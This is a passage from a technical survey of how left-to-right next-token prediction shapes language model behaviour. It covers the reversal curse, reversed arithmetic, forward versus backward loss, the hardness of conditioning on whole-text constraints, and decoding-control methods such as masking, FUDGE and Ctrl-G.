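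Long problems are harder because a longer plan offers more chances for a fatal mistake. They also require more working, and Gemini's failures often occurred close to the maximum length it could generate.

The effects of wording are easier to separate from those of token order, because renaming the terms in a problem leaves its structure unchanged. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the words for relations such as "on" in stages. A language model's success rate on Blocksworld fell from 67.5% with the ordinary words to 40% with all of them replaced, as it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. The 2,048-token cap on its output may have made the drop larger. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed problem. *EvoPlan*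 (2026), a study of robot planning, also found that misleading names led to longer reasoning, and that a higher token limit per attempt mattered more than extra attempts.

Some questions require a model to consider every possible plan. In the three-block problem, the hand must hold A at some point in any valid plan. Confirming this means ruling out all plans that leave A where it is, whereas checking whether the hand can pick up A now requires only the current state. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested both kinds of question on open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer written reasoning helped with single actions, but did little for questions about what every plan must include or whether a state is reachable. The researchers also had models keep files of states to explore, states already visited and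 dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use the files, they worked no better than ordinary written reasoning. Such questions are hard in any token order, and o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals may have had the same cause.

The prompts in all these tests contained every rule and fact the model needed, but much of that information is missing in everyday planning. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a model may know what a wedding plan usually includes without being able to produce one that someone could carry out. Passing the problem to a classical planner doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to describe the problem correctly. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) found that recent models such as GPT-5.5 can nearly always translate a written problem into a form that a planner accepts, but the translation doesn't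 always match the problem the user meant, so the planner can return a valid plan that doesn't solve the user's problem.

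## Does a fixed order make some things harder to learn?

Although the chain rule holds for every order of prediction, some orders are much harder for a network to learn than others.

### Adding from the wrong end

People add two numbers from the last column to the first, carrying as they go, but a left-to-right model has to start with the first digit of the answer. That digit can depend on the last digit of either number, since 128 + 371 is 499 but 128 + 372 is 500. For three-digit numbers, the model has to learn a function of six digits, with a million possible inputs. If it writes the answer backwards, each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry, which gives 200 possible inputs. The carry doesn't appear in the text, but the model can work it out from the previous column. Reversing the path made the path-star puzzle easy for much the same reason.

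In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on both formats, using the ordinary next-token loss. With answers in the usual order, it got about 87% of three-digit sums right, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers it got 99.97% right, and most of the improvement came suddenly, at around 2,500 examples. The reversed examples also had a symbol marking each end, which the ordinary ones lacked, so the order may not account for the whole gap. When the examples showed each column's digit and carry before the answer, the model needed only 2,000 of them to add perfectly, even though the final answer was in the usual order.

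Large models no longer have trouble with such sums, as GPT-5's running totals over thousands of steps showed. The small models are still useful because researchers can observe what they learn first. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learn the first digit of a sum first and the last digit last, the reverse of the order in which people carry. This may be because the first digit is easy to get nearly right. In a three-digit sum, the units can affect the hundreds only if the tens digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that teacher forcing also provides a shortcut here, because the true first digits make some later digits more likely than others.

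### The reversal curse

A developer can reverse the digits of a sum, but most facts reach a model in whatever order people happened to write them. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They used invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. They also included other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that facts can be reversed. These are the largest model's scores, in percent:

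| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match and so was stricter on descriptions than on names. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and different training settings did not help.

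The researchers then tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts because it covered only parents that GPT-4 had already named, which favors the forward direction, and because GPT-4 may have learned in post-training to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

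When the researchers put the statement in the prompt, after three worked examples, even a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 reversed it almost every time, so the models did not lack the necessary logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also concludes from controlled experiments that a poor grasp of inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", does not cause the failure. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

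### Which direction the loss trains

The cause is visible in the loss. For a sentence with name A followed by description B, and leaving out the words in between, it is

L = −log P(A) − log P(B | A)

Training on text where A comes before B raises the probability of B after A, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of A after B because the loss has no P(A | B) term. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) found the same failure in small transformers with different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and position encodings, so these details are unlikely to be responsible.

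Probability theory does link the two directions:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

A program could therefore use a model with the reversal curse to find the director of "A Journey Through Time". For every name A on a list, it would calculate P(A) × P(B | A), where B is the description, and choose the name with the highest result. But when the prompt contains only the description, the network has to produce the name directly, which is a separate computation that it was never trained to do.

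*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one case of a wider problem. A model has the factorisation curse if multiplying its predictions for a text gives a different probability in another order than in the training order. In the miniature language, a model might correctly give "hot tea" a probability of 0.3 from left to right, yet be badly wrong about which word comes before "tea". Similarly, a model trained on a list of soccer players, with each name before the player's details, might recite the whole list and still invent an answer when asked which player has a given nationality and position.

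### Training in both directions

The obvious remedy is to train on reversed text as well, but the result depends on how the text is reversed. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on artificial pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key. Adding a copy of each text with all its tokens in reverse order did not change these results. In the earlier example, such a copy would teach the model to follow the description with "Barrington" and then "Daphne", whereas the answer has to start with "Daphne". Swapping the key and value while keeping the tokens within each in their original order solved the task.

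In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed this method for language models in general. The model trains on every word twice, once in each direction. For the same amount of text, this also improved results on standard tests. They argue that even training on the entire internet would leave the problem in place, because most facts appear rarely, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

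However, training on reversed copies of text can cause errors with one-way relations such as "Alice likes Bob", which does not imply that Bob likes Alice. In tests by Kitouni and colleagues, a model trained this way confused the two directions 44% of the time. Adding symbols to mark the reversed copies reduced this to zero.

They got the same result without reversed copies by hiding a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and training the model to restore them. Hiding a fixed share, as BERT does, reached only about 20% on the keys and values in either direction, partly because some items were longer than the hidden stretch. (XLNet uses random orders for a similar purpose.) The advantage was smaller on real text. After training on Wikipedia passages, a 100-million-parameter model answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for a left-to-right model of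 the same size. It did worse on forward questions, at 11% against 14%.

A model can also learn the reverse direction while keeping its causal mask and next-token loss. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested a method in which each training text contains a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, which the model learns to write. If the hidden words are the name, the model has to predict the name from the description. On Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 45.0% in the reverse direction after this training and close to zero after ordinary training. BERT, which reads in both directions, scored 86.4%. Both models fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name, so the training must sometimes require the model to predict the name from the description.

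Even then, the models seem to learn each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' internal state for a fact remained far from their state for its reverse, and they found no simple transformation from one to the other. They conclude that the two directions behave like separate entries in memory.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data. Their 1-billion-parameter left-to-right model then succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. Given this result, Kitouni and colleagues' description of the factorisation curse as an inherent failure of next-token prediction now looks too strong.

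### How much of the problem remains?

Commercial models train on so much text that it states many facts in both orders, and their reversal problem is much milder. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which band first played there. To exclude facts that a model had never learned, the researchers counted only those it could supply when given the original passage up to the answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. All but one of the models did worse on the reverse questions.

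When the researchers offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones for four models and easier for the other nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the association but have trouble retrieving it from the less familiar end. The formula for P(A | B) suggests that a list of options helps because a model can check each name in the direction it learned. Written reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. It might help in the same way, if the model comes up with candidates and then checks them, but the study did not test this explanation.

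### Is text easier to predict forwards?

The reversal curse concerns questions that run against the order of the training text. A model trained to predict the previous token would have the curse in the opposite direction, so it does not show that one direction is better overall. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, compared the two directions by training identical networks on the same text, forwards and backwards. With 405 million parameters, the loss per token was:

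| Language | Forwards | Backwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 2.65% |

For English, perplexity was 17.8 forwards and 18.2 backwards. The difference is small, but forward prediction did better in all 11 languages tested, and also in recurrent networks once they were large enough. Training the tokenizer on reversed text did not change this result. The gap widened with longer contexts and larger models, and the smallest English model did slightly better backwards.

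Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, found a gap of 2.1% to 2.4% between the two losses for English models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the losses converge to similar levels when models train from scratch. These findings may not conflict, since a gap of 1 or 2% is easy to miss on a graph of the whole training run.

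If both models were perfect, their losses would be equal, so the gap must come from what networks can compute or learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this with two prime numbers followed by their product. The lowest possible loss was 17.6 per example in either direction. The forward model, which had to multiply, got its loss down to 22.2, while the backward model, which had to factor, got down only to 30.2. The backward model gained less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product.

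Ordinary prose contains little factoring, so they also propose a more general explanation, which a small example can illustrate. Take four binary digits x₁ to x₄ and compute four more, keeping only whether each sum is odd (1) or even (0):

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄

Each y depends on at most two of the x's, but recovering x₄ requires all four y's, because x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄. Rules with few dependencies in one direction often have many in the other, and in the experiments transformers learned rules with few dependencies more easily. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that languages may have evolved simpler rules in the forward direction because people pass on language in that order. They tested the idea only on artificial languages, and it doesn't yet explain why the gap is larger in French than in English.

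### Answering questions backwards

A higher loss does not make a backward model worse at everything. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. The forward model chose the answer with the highest probability given the question, adjusted for length. The backward model chose the answer that made the question most probable. Some of the results for the models with 8 billion parameters, in percent correct:

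| Test | Forward model | Backward model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 38.9 | 37.1 |
| ARC (school science) | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 71.6 | 49.2 |

The backward model did better than the forward model on the first four tests and worse on the other seven, often by a wide margin. It also did better on the same four tests at 2 billion parameters and with different training data. On a neuroscience test, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that forward and backward versions of GPT-2 scored about the same, even though the backward ones had higher perplexity.

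Part of the backward model's success may come from the scoring method. A forward model compares the probabilities of different answers, and a correct answer can lose because its probability is divided among several wordings, such as "dog" and "puppy". The backward model scores the same text, the question, for every candidate answer. But a forward model could do this too if the prompt put the answer before the question, so the experiment does not separate the effect of training order from that of the scoring method.

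Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the better direction is the one with fewer plausible continuations. In a four-digit multiplication experiment, which removed the differences in wording, each model did better when it read the factors before predicting the product, which for the backward model meant putting the product first in the text. On the real tests, the direction with less uncertainty usually did better, except on CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA.

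### When the right answer is an unlikely one

Some failures that researchers trace to next-token prediction have little to do with order. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave models tasks with exactly one correct answer, where it should not matter how natural that answer sounds. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

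How common the task was also mattered. Shifting every letter by 13 places is a popular cipher online, while shifting by 12 is rare. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but when the same sentence was encoded with the 12-place cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

These errors make sense for a system that combines uncertain evidence with expectations. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes GPT-4o working through a cipher correctly but then writing "ranker" instead of the meaningless "rakibo". Suppose, for illustration, that the model's working favors "rakibo" by 20 to 1, but "ranker" is 1,000 times more common in text. Combining the two gives odds of 50 to 1 for "ranker". On ordinary text, favoring the more common word would usually correct a mistake. If the model were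 certain of its decoding, the word's frequency would make no difference.

Changing the order of prediction would not remove this effect. The likely and unlikely word lists in McCoy and colleagues' test require the same steps in the same order, so order can't explain the difference between 97% and 53% accuracy. Maximum likelihood training produces the preference for common text, and would also produce it in a model that predicted backwards or filled in blanks. McCoy and colleagues use "autoregression" to mean the whole task of predicting the next word in internet text, and they tested only left-to-right models. Order does matter in reversed addition and the reversal curse, where the same content is easy or hard depending on which part comes first.

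Training on rewards reduces the effect without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write longer reasoning when the answer was improbable. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but a difference returned when the tasks got harder. For example, when the words all began with the same letter, it sorted them better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The researchers suggest letting the model run code as one remedy, since a program that shifts letters works equally well whether or not the result is a word.

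## Why is it hard to impose a condition on the whole text?

A left-to-right model can easily write a sentence that starts with "love", because a program can supply the word and let the model continue. Making a sentence end with "love" is much harder, because the earlier words have to lead to that word, and the model's next-token probabilities don't directly show which beginnings are likely to do so.

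### The exact rule

Let s be the text so far, y a possible next token and C a global condition, which is a requirement on the finished text as a whole. Bayes' rule gives the probability of y among the texts that meet C:

P(y | s, C) = P(y | s) × P(C | s, y) / P(C | s)

P(C | s, y) is the continuation probability, the chance that the finished text will meet C if the model continues as usual from s and y. The denominator is the same for every y, so a program can multiply each token's ordinary probability by its continuation probability, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

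Suppose a text in the miniature language has to end in "tea". The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "hot" and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "cold", so the probability of "hot" should fall from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. Following this rule at every step gives the same distribution as letting the model write freely and discarding every text that fails the condition.

A fixed beginning needs no continuation probability, because every text that continues from it meets the condition. A last word or an exact length does need one. So does a missing middle, since the text after the gap is a condition on what the model has yet to write. (A right-to-left model would find a fixed ending easy and a fixed beginning hard.)

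The exact probability that a continuation will meet a condition is a sum over exponentially many continuations, like the values in the earlier energy-based models. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that this is true even when the text only has to end in "love". In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) estimate that finding the probability of a token K places ahead involves about V^(K−1) sequences, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With OLMo 2's 100,278 tokens, looking ten places ahead would involve about 10⁴⁵ sequences.

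People usually impose a condition by asking for it in the prompt. This is easy for the model because a prompt is a fixed beginning, but it produces a different distribution from that of the unprompted texts that meet the condition. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma write texts of 30 tokens. Without instructions, only about 1 text in 435 contained "amazing", and the word could appear almost anywhere. When the prompt asked for the word, it tended to come early and the texts were less varied.

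### What goes wrong with masking

A method called masking takes less computation. It forbids only the tokens that would make the condition impossible to meet, which amounts to replacing every continuation probability above zero with 1.

Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. A valid ending follows A 1% of the time and always follows B:

| First token | Ordinary probability | Continuation probability | Product | Exact conditioning | Masking |
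|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

Suppose a model freely writes 1,000 texts, of which 900 start with A and 100 start with B. Only 9 of the texts that start with A end validly, but all 100 that start with B do. So 9 of the 109 valid texts, or about 8%, start with A. Masking allows both tokens because either can lead to a valid ending, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time. After A, masking forces the model into endings that it would rarely have written.

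Developers use masking to make models write valid computer code or JSON, a common format for exchanging data. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program tracks which tokens the format's grammar allows next and masks the rest. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can bias the output, using a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the open model Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with masking. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and the mask allowed both, but after a 0 the only valid string was 00000, which doesn't end in 1.

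The bias doesn't depend on the prompt. If every digit were equally likely, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, as Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Parser Already Knows*.

According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026), masking is exact only when all the allowed tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid text. In the paper's tests of Qwen3-8B, the statistical distance between masking and exact conditioning, which can be at most 1, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of JSON texts and reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets. The bracket test is extreme because, without masking, the model would write a valid string only about once in 10 million attempts. Speculative decoding doesn't remove the bias, since it reproduces the large model's masked distribution.

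Forcing a required word into the text causes a similar problem. Kim and colleagues let Gemma write 29 tokens and added "amazing" as the last one if it had not yet appeared. Every text then met the condition, but the KL divergence from the correctly conditioned distribution to the distribution of these texts was 6.06. That is almost the same as the divergence for the original model, which rarely produces the word: −ln(1/435), or 6.07.

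The harm caused by masking's bias varies in practice. Park and colleagues compared masking with a method that gradually corrects the bias, using the open model Mistral 7B on 30 small programming problems. The two methods solved almost the same problems. The correcting method produced correct programs 38% more often on one type of problem and 73% less often on the other, where the correction took effect more slowly.

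### How a fixed length can hide a counting problem

Continuation probabilities probably can't be computed efficiently for every left-to-right model, even without listing every continuation. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that an efficient method for all such models would also efficiently solve problems that most researchers believe have no efficient solution.

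The proof uses an artificial model built around a logical formula with n variables. The model first writes n random digits, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If this assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end token immediately. If not, it writes one of two filler tokens, each with probability 1/2, and then the end token. Every next-token probability is easy to compute because checking a single assignment is quick.

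A text has n + 1 tokens, including the end token, only if its assignment satisfies the formula. Therefore

P(length is n + 1) = number of satisfying assignments / 2ⁿ

Even a condition as simple as "write exactly five tokens" can require counting the solutions of a formula. For the four-variable formula from the earlier discussion of satisfiability, the text is five tokens long with probability 11/16. That probability is 1 if the first digit is 1 and 3/8 if it is 0, so exact conditioning must choose 1 as the first digit with probability 8/11, as before.

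Such counting problems belong to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which concerns how many solutions exist, rather than whether one exists, as in NP. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since any count above zero means that a solution exists. It can also be much harder. For example, when every clause of a formula has only two variables, a program can quickly decide whether a solution exists, but counting the solutions is still #P-hard.

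Pachet and Roy conclude that conditioning exactly on a text's length is #P-hard in general. Conditioning on a syllable count is also #P-hard, because length is the special case in which every token has one syllable. Filling in a missing middle is #P-hard too, because the text after the gap could be an end token at a fixed position, which fixes the text's length.

In this proof the condition is simple and the difficulty comes from the model, but a condition can also be hard to impose on a simple model. Nie and colleagues show that computing continuation probabilities is #P-hard for grammars in general, even if the model chooses each token independently of the earlier ones.

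### Why models with a short memory escape

The difficulty largely disappears for Markov models, such as n-gram models, which use only a fixed number of recent tokens. Suppose a model writes only "la" and "dee". After "la", it writes "la" with probability 0.9 and "dee" with probability 0.1. After "dee", the two are equally likely. A program can work out the chance of "dee" at a later position one step at a time:

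| Places ahead | Chance of "dee" if the current word is "la" | Chance of "dee" if the current word is "dee" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.22 |

Each row depends only on the row above. For example, 0.14 is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50. All texts that end in "la" share one entry, however they began, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the distance. Boyd and colleagues put the computation at K × V² for a vocabulary of V tokens, compared with V^(K−1) for left-to-right models in general. A similar table can find the most probable text by keeping the best continuation at each step instead of adding them all.

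A transformer's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire text so far, so two texts that end in the same word may need different entries, and the table could need a row for every possible beginning. A model with a shorter memory would need a smaller table, but its predictions would be worse. Some practical systems therefore use a simpler model only to estimate the continuation probabilities, as *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes.

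### Finding the most probable text

Another way to control a model is to look for its single most probable text, with or without a condition, but this is also hard in general. In Pachet and Roy's artificial model, every text with a satisfying assignment has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. A text with any other assignment has half that probability, because the probability is split between two fillers. Finding the most probable text therefore determines whether the formula has a solution, so it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that for a common type of recurrent network, no program can find the most probable text in every case. With a polynomial limit on the text's length, the problem becomes NP-complete.

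Exact search can still work on real models. Adding a token never makes a text more probable, so a program can abandon any partial text whose probability has fallen below that of the most probable complete text found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this method with an English-to-German translation model on 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

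Beam search, the usual method, had hidden this problem. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step, here ten. It missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time and never returned an empty one. Its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 2.1 for exact search. A larger model did better but still assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

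Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models for favoring short translations. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that even a perfect model could have this problem. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If one abstract in a trillion in the training data is blank, a perfect model would make a blank far more probable than any particular good abstract, but ordinary sampling would produce a blank only once in a trillion attempts.

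They also tested LLaMA, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. When they required a translation model's output to have a given length, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient. But this search took so much computation that they stopped at 12 tokens.

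### Can training build the condition in?

There may be no efficient left-to-right model that a developer could train to follow the conditioned distribution and so avoid computing continuation probabilities. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient left-to-right model and an easily checked condition for which no efficient left-to-right model has exactly the conditioned distribution.

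Their proof adapts Lin and colleagues' argument. The original model, which is easy to run, generates a formula followed by any assignment, and the condition keeps only the texts whose assignment satisfies the formula. An efficient left-to-right model of those texts would again solve satisfiability. This version needs a weaker assumption because it covers one fixed program instead of models whose parameters can grow with the length of the text. However, the theorem applies only to an exact match and does not rule out a close approximation.

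### What worst-case hardness means for ordinary requests

These proofs show that no efficient method works for every model and condition, but not that a request for a 12-syllable line is one of the hard cases. Pachet and Roy's model checks a logical formula to determine when to stop, and there is no evidence that the lengths of ordinary sentences depend on anything similar.

Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a syllable count by one or produce only an approximate rhyme. The results are compatible with such mistakes, but the mistakes could have simpler causes. For example, tokens do not directly show how many syllables a word has, so the model may miscount.

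When a model's texts meet a condition fairly often, discarding the ones that don't gives exact results in a reasonable number of attempts. The example with A and B takes about nine attempts per valid text, while "amazing" takes 435. A program can also estimate a continuation probability by having the model finish the text many times.

Small errors in these estimates matter more when valid endings are rare. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within δ of the true value, the error in the next-token distribution is at most

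δ / (c − δ)

where c is the average continuation probability under masking, and c is greater than δ. With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02 when c is 0.5. When c is 0.02, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

A model that writes a chain of thought can also draft a line, count the syllables and try again before answering. The result may satisfy the request without matching the conditioned distribution, but someone who wants one good line is unlikely to mind. The exact distribution matters more when a program needs many samples, such as varied test cases for software.

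## Which methods control the output, and what do they cost?

To condition a left-to-right model exactly, a program has to multiply each possible next token's probability by the probability that the text will meet the condition if that token is chosen. The program can rarely compute this second probability, and methods that control a trained model differ mainly in how they estimate it. Other methods change the model itself so that it meets the condition more often on its own.

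### Discarding the failures

Rejection sampling generates complete texts and discards those that fail a condition C. It is exact and needs no estimate, but each accepted text takes 1/P(C) attempts on average, where P(C) is the probability that a text from the model meets the condition.

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of attempts needed by first training a copy of the model to meet the condition more often, then discarding any outputs that still failed to meet it. For texts that had to contain "amazing", the share of outputs accepted rose from 0.23% to 41.6%, so the average number of attempts fell from 435 to 2.4. For stories that had to start badly and end happily, the share rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

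The accepted texts no longer follow the conditioned distribution exactly. If g is that distribution, a′ is the trained copy's, and g′ is the distribution of the copy's accepted texts, then

KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log(share accepted)

Neither part of the right-hand side can be negative, so bringing the copy closer to g limits both the distortion and the wasted attempts. Training the copy required generating 800,000 texts. The trained copy saves about 433 attempts per accepted text, so it takes roughly 1,850 accepted texts to make up for the training, or more if you count the updates to the model. Someone who needs fewer would do better to sample from the original model and discard the failures.

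### Predicting how the text will turn out

Another approach trains a small classifier to estimate the continuation probability. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) labeled every prefix of a text with an attribute of the finished text, such as whether it was formal. A classifier trained on these prefixes learns to predict the finished text's attribute from a partial text. During generation, the program multiplies the classifier's estimate by the language model's probability for each of the 200 most likely next tokens.

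The FUDGE paper tested its method on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. GPT-2 had to write a second line that rhymed with the first, had ten syllables in the right meter and ended a sentence. It never succeeded alone, but it succeeded 21% of the time after fine-tuning and 44% of the time with FUDGE. Shakespeare's own lines passed the strict automatic check only 45% of the time. In one couplet, the model needed a rhyme for "fear" and had three syllables left. It could have written "clear" immediately, but wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. The lines became less natural, with perplexity rising from 44 to 71.

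PPLM adjusts the network's internal state at each step to make an attribute more likely, but it never produced a correct couplet. GeDi and DExperts compare the next-token probabilities of language models with opposite tendencies, such as a toxic and a non-toxic one. None of these methods guarantees that the output will meet a condition, and FUDGE needs a new classifier for each new kind.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* avoids that training by using a classifier that scores finished texts. For each likely token, the program generates one rough continuation, then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the scores of similar continuations. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text in ten fell from 37% to 0.25%. Choosing the least toxic of several complete texts reduced it to 2.75%. The texts' perplexity rose from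 12.2 to 14.9.

### A simpler model that can look ahead

A program can compute continuation probabilities exactly for a model with a short memory, as it did for the model that wrote only "la" and "dee". A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a more flexible model of this kind. At each step, it moves to one of a fixed number of hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on its previous state, and then produces a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A developer can train an HMM to imitate a language model, then use the HMM's continuation probabilities in place of the language model's.

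*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced this method, called GeLaTo, for outputs that must include certain keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any condition that a finite automaton can check, in a system called Ctrl-G. A finite automaton is a simple program that reads one token at a time and stores only which of a fixed set of states it is in, such as "the phrase has not appeared yet".

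Suppose a text must contain "dee", which has not appeared yet, and there are three words left to write. In the earlier "la" and "dee" model, the chance that "dee" appears within two words of a "la" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. That model stands in for the HMM here, and the language model gives "dee" a probability of 2% and "la" 98%. Writing "dee" meets the condition, so its weight is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The weight of "la" is 0.98 × 0.19 = 0.186. The probability of "dee" rises from 2% to about 10%. If the model writes "la" twice, "la" has zero weight for the last word, so the last word must be "dee".

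This guarantees that the text meets the condition even if the HMM approximates the language model poorly, although the text is then less natural. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", a program that only masked impossible tokens wrote unrelated fragments and then attached the phrase, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In a test of writing a sentence with three to five given concepts, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G included all of them every time, while FUDGE did so 47% of the time.

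Zhang and colleagues also had people rate passages inserted into stories. The passages had to include certain phrases, be a certain length, or both. Ctrl-G, using a 7-billion-parameter model, met the conditions and scored above 3 out of 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4. When asked to continue a story without conditions, GPT-4 wrote better passages. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the results don't show how Ctrl-G compares with current ones.

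The method's computation grows in proportion to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of transitions in the automaton, and h is the number of states in the HMM. The HMM for the story test had 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on 5 million texts from the language model. For each passage, they generated 128 candidates and kept the most probable, as they did for the other models.

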